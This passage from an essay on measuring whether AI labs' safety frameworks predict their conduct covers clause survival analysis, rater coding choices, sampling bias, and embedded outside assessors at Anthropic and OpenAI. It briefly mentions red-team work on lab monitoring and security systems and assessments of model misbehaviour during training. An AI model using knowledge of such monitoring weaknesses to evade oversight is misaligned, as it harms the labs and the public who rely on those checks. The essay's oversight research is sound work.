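Luck could also explain the pattern. If someone split the same ten clauses at random into two groups of five, the first group would contain at least four of the six kept clauses 26% of the time. To be reasonably confident that a gap of 0.04 was real, the organisers would need about 80 independent clauses, which would make the gap twice its standard error. They would need nearly 160 for an 80% chance of detecting it.

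### How one coding decision changes the result

Now suppose the lab had revised two of the four failed clauses, one testable and one vague, before they were tested. The forecasts stay the same, but the raters can treat the revisions in three ways.

| How the two revisions count | Baseline | Literal reader (skill) | Selective reader (skill) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As failures | 0.24 | 0.3625 (−0.51) | 0.20 (0.17) |
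| As successes | 0.20 | 0.1825 (0.09) | 0.16 (0.20) |
| As observations cut short, and left out | 0.21 | 0.2275 (−0.08) | 0.15 (0.29) |

The literal reader goes from much worse than the baseline to slightly better than it, although neither the forecasts nor the lab's behavior has changed. The selective reader beats the baseline in every row, but that result depends on which baseline is used. If revisions count as successes, the lab kept eight of its ten clauses, and a baseline of 80% would have scored 0.16, the same as the selective reader.

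Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives a reason to count revisions as failures. He wants labs to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because people rationalise when they are rushing towards a release. He accepts that labs must sometimes loosen a rule, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when an event is about to trigger the rule.

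Counting revisions as successes is a poor way to score a forecast, though it may be fair when assigning blame, since the lab never acted against the text in force.

Leaving out revised clauses could skew the results, because labs probably don't revise clauses at random. Anthropic narrowed its security rule on insiders about a week before the rule would have applied to Claude Opus 4. If labs mostly revise the rules they would otherwise break, the remaining clauses make their record look better than it should.

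Organisers can avoid much of this trouble by asking about a developer's actions instead of the clauses in its policy. For example, they could ask, "Will Anthropic train a model above its automated-research threshold before 2028 without protection against state-level attackers?" and judge the answer the same way even if the policy has changed by then.

Raters can also disagree about whether a condition arose. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration of the company's research below the threshold of a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company added in the private version that it "seems plausible" that the acceleration did exceed that factor. A rater with the public version would record that the condition hadn't arisen, while a rater with the private version might call it uncertain. The question therefore has to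 specify what evidence will settle it.

### How long does a clause last?

Medical researchers have a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They know how long those patients have survived so far, but not how long they will live. Survival analysis uses this partial information, and it works for clauses too. The table applies it to six real clauses.

| Clause | Months in force | What happened | Estimated share of clauses surviving |
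| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty | 10 | Removed | 83% |
| Anthropic's tests every three months | 13 | Loosened | 67% |
| OpenAI's tests of fine-tuned models | 16 | Removed | 50% |
| OpenAI's halt for Critical models | 17 | In force in September 2026 | 50% |
| Anthropic's tests for the next safety level | 18 | Withdrawn | 25% |
| Anthropic's duty to pause | 29 | Withdrawn | 0% |

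The last column uses the Kaplan–Meier method. All six clauses were still in force when xAI removed its limit after ten months, which left five of six, or 83%. Four of the remaining five survived the change at 13 months, so the estimate falls to 83% × 4/5, or 67%. OpenAI's halting rule counts as surviving until month 17, then leaves the calculation without lowering the estimate. Only two clauses are still under observation at month 18, so losing one halves the estimate to 25%.

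Half of these clauses were gone after 16 months. A forecaster could combine a survival estimate like this with a separate estimate of compliance. If a rule has a 50% chance of lasting until a model triggers it, and the lab would then follow it 80% of the time, there is a 40% chance that the rule will still be in place and the lab will follow it.

The 16-month figure is unreliable because these clauses are well known largely for having changed. A proper study would follow every clause in every framework from its first publication, including those that have never changed.

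The researchers would also have to define when a clause ends. Anthropic's duty to pause lasted 29 months, or 13 if it ended when the company added the broad exception for rivals in October 2024. Using the shorter figure also lowers the median for the six clauses to 13 months. xAI's limit stayed in the text for ten months, but xAI first released a model that exceeded it after only six days. A good analysis would estimate separate rates for breaking a rule and removing it, since a rule can fail either way.

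With more data, researchers could test whether a clause is more likely to be removed when it places a greater burden on the lab or when its trigger is closer to being met. A common rule of thumb calls for at least ten removals for each factor in a statistical model of this kind, and the table has only five in total. Changes also come in batches. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. If a company deletes ten clauses while rewriting its whole policy in one day, the deletions should be counted mostly as one event.

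### Why the record misleads

A single episode can test several clauses, and their outcomes may be correlated. OpenAI's handling of Astra tested clauses about halting, safeguards during development, release and internal approval within a few weeks, and the same executives responded to all of them. Suppose a researcher has 80 clauses from 20 episodes, four from each, and outcomes within an episode have a correlation of 0.5. By the standard formula, 80 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5), these clauses provide about as much information as 32 independent ones. The researcher should therefore calculate margins of error from whole episodes rather than individual clauses.

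Old language models could partly relieve the shortage. If a model's training data ends before a lab published its framework, the data contains neither the framework nor later events. Organisers could have the model forecast past episodes with and without the framework in its prompt. They would have to keep later news out of the prompt, and an old model may forecast poorly, but each extra forecast costs very little.

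The episodes that outsiders know about are a biased sample. Suppose a lab has 100 occasions to follow its rules and does so on 90. Watchdogs find eight of the ten failures, but outsiders learn of only 12 of the 90 successes. The compliance rate among the 20 known cases is then 60%, not 90%. Labs bias the sample toward compliance when they announce a pause or a cancelled release, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

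The best remedy is to choose the occasions before anyone knows the results. Organisers could include every model that the four labs release in a given year and a random sample of the clauses that apply to each. This would include the uneventful launches that no journalist covers, but it would still miss internal compliance that nobody reports.

A document can also score well just because it describes what the lab already planned to do. If a lab plans to publish risk reports twice a year and then promises to, readers of the promise will forecast the reports correctly, even though the promise didn't change what the lab did. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what to expect, but once the plan becomes inconvenient, a promise that merely described it gives the lab no extra reason to keep to the plan.

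A framework could predict a pause without causing it, as a barometer predicts rain. The proposed test can show that people who read the framework made better forecasts, but not that the lab would have behaved differently without it. A legislator deciding whether to make such rules compulsory needs to know whether they change behaviour, which requires a comparison between labs. Ideally, two similar labs would have the same kind of incident when only one had a halting rule. Wang and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which companies report what they did about a commitment six months after making it. Such reports could help show whether a company had changed its conduct, though it would have an obvious interest in claiming that it had.

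The test could influence how a lab behaves. If a widely read forecast gave a lab a 20% chance of keeping a promise, embarrassment might lead the lab to keep it. The organisers can prevent this by sealing the forecasts until the deadline.

### Trackers, platforms and risk reports

Policy trackers are the best source for the wording of safety documents. For example, Stelling and colleagues supported their 780 scores with quotations that record the wording at a known date. They warn that without change logs and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment. Trackers show when a clause appeared and disappeared, which survival analysis requires, but they seldom show whether the lab obeyed it.

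Surveys come a little closer to measuring predictive value. In one by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI selected a fixed answer confirming that it had commissioned outside testing before a release. It named the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and added that testers had received early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates. Fixed answers are easy to code, and researchers can check them with the testers the company names. A company is less likely to volunteer an answer that makes it look bad, so a blank should count as missing, not as a "no".

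Public forecasting platforms can supply probabilities that nobody can quietly revise later. Metaculus combines probabilities submitted by its users, while Manifold users trade with play money. Either would have made Hermle and Leicht's 2024 prediction much easier to score, because a platform question requires a probability and a deadline.

A platform's probability can't serve as the baseline, however, because some of its users will have read the lab's framework and others will have copied their estimates from those who did. It works better as a harder benchmark. If people who have studied the document beat the crowd's forecast from the same day, they probably found something in the text that the crowd had missed. Platform users also choose which questions to write, and they will write more about a possible pause at OpenAI than about the deadline for a routine report. Organisers who want ordinary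 clauses in the sample would have to write those questions themselves.

Risk reports and outside reviews of them can settle some questions about what happened inside a lab. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The four companies are easier to compare because they took part in the same month-long exercise. But participation was voluntary, and xAI didn't take part. Researchers using the results should also ask whether any company could have withdrawn without the public hearing about it.

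A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Such a test can show whether a safeguard works as the lab describes, which a reader can't learn from a policy or model card.

### Assessors inside the labs

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work in their offices. This could fill the largest gap in the data, because these assessors can observe a rule that a lab follows quietly or a threshold that it declines to announce. In a September pledge quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), Amodei gave such assessors the job of verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments".

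Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto its findings. Anthropic can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

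The loss of the veto is an improvement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block it altogether. Anthropic didn't block or redact any of it, but a researcher who collected reviews written under those terms couldn't be sure that the published ones were typical.

Redactions are still a problem. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had them, and Anthropic said they were aimed at information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose where the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A rater can use that table to mark an outcome as "settled by an assessor, evidence withheld", which is weaker than an outcome anyone can check but better than a guess.

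OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some findings. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce describes its terms in some detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, as does Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

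| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Six weeks from early December | Four months |
| Access | Employee-like | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems |
| Company's control over reports | Can require some redactions | Can request redactions | Can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
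| Other limits | Not all evidence can appear in public | No published results on internal-only models | Staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging limit for measuring predictive value. OpenAI's halting rule applies while a model is in development, so the evidence on whether OpenAI followed it will often concern a model that nobody outside the company has used. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will read only about released models. Transluce will, however, report which requests for access OpenAI declined, and over several assessments those refusals could become useful data.

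*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, accused OpenAI of limiting Apollo's assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive finding, a concern outside researchers raised in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

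The programme would have made a good test question. On 12 September, according to Mowshowitz, Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic by giving embedded evaluators employee-level access. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable, and researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the programme fell far short of the promise. A question written on 13 September could have asked whether any outside team would have employee-level access at OpenAI by the end of November. A reader who trusted the pledge and answered 90% would have scored 0.81, while a sceptic who answered 30% would have scored 0.09. A later deadline could change the result, because Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

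Some critics doubt that the assessors are independent enough for their findings to be conclusive. SE Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can revoke its access. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who work on site, although Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot.

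These are good reasons to use a second rater from elsewhere, but the assessors' evidence still has some value. METR questioned Anthropic's public finding on the automated-research threshold, which is some evidence of METR's independence. It wasn't a hard test, though, because Anthropic had already conceded much the same in its private report.

An assessor would need to publish very little to measure compliance, so few trade secrets would be revealed. Twice a year, it could list a lab's main clauses and state whether each clause's condition arose and whether the lab did what it had written. Ten clauses at each of four labs would produce 80 outcomes a year. But with the same correlation of 0.5 among clauses checked together, those 80 would provide only as much information as about 15 independent outcomes, and it would take more than five years to collect the equivalent of 80 independent outcomes.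 The labs would probably have rewritten most of the clauses by then, so the organisers would need to save the new text and collect new forecasts after every revision.
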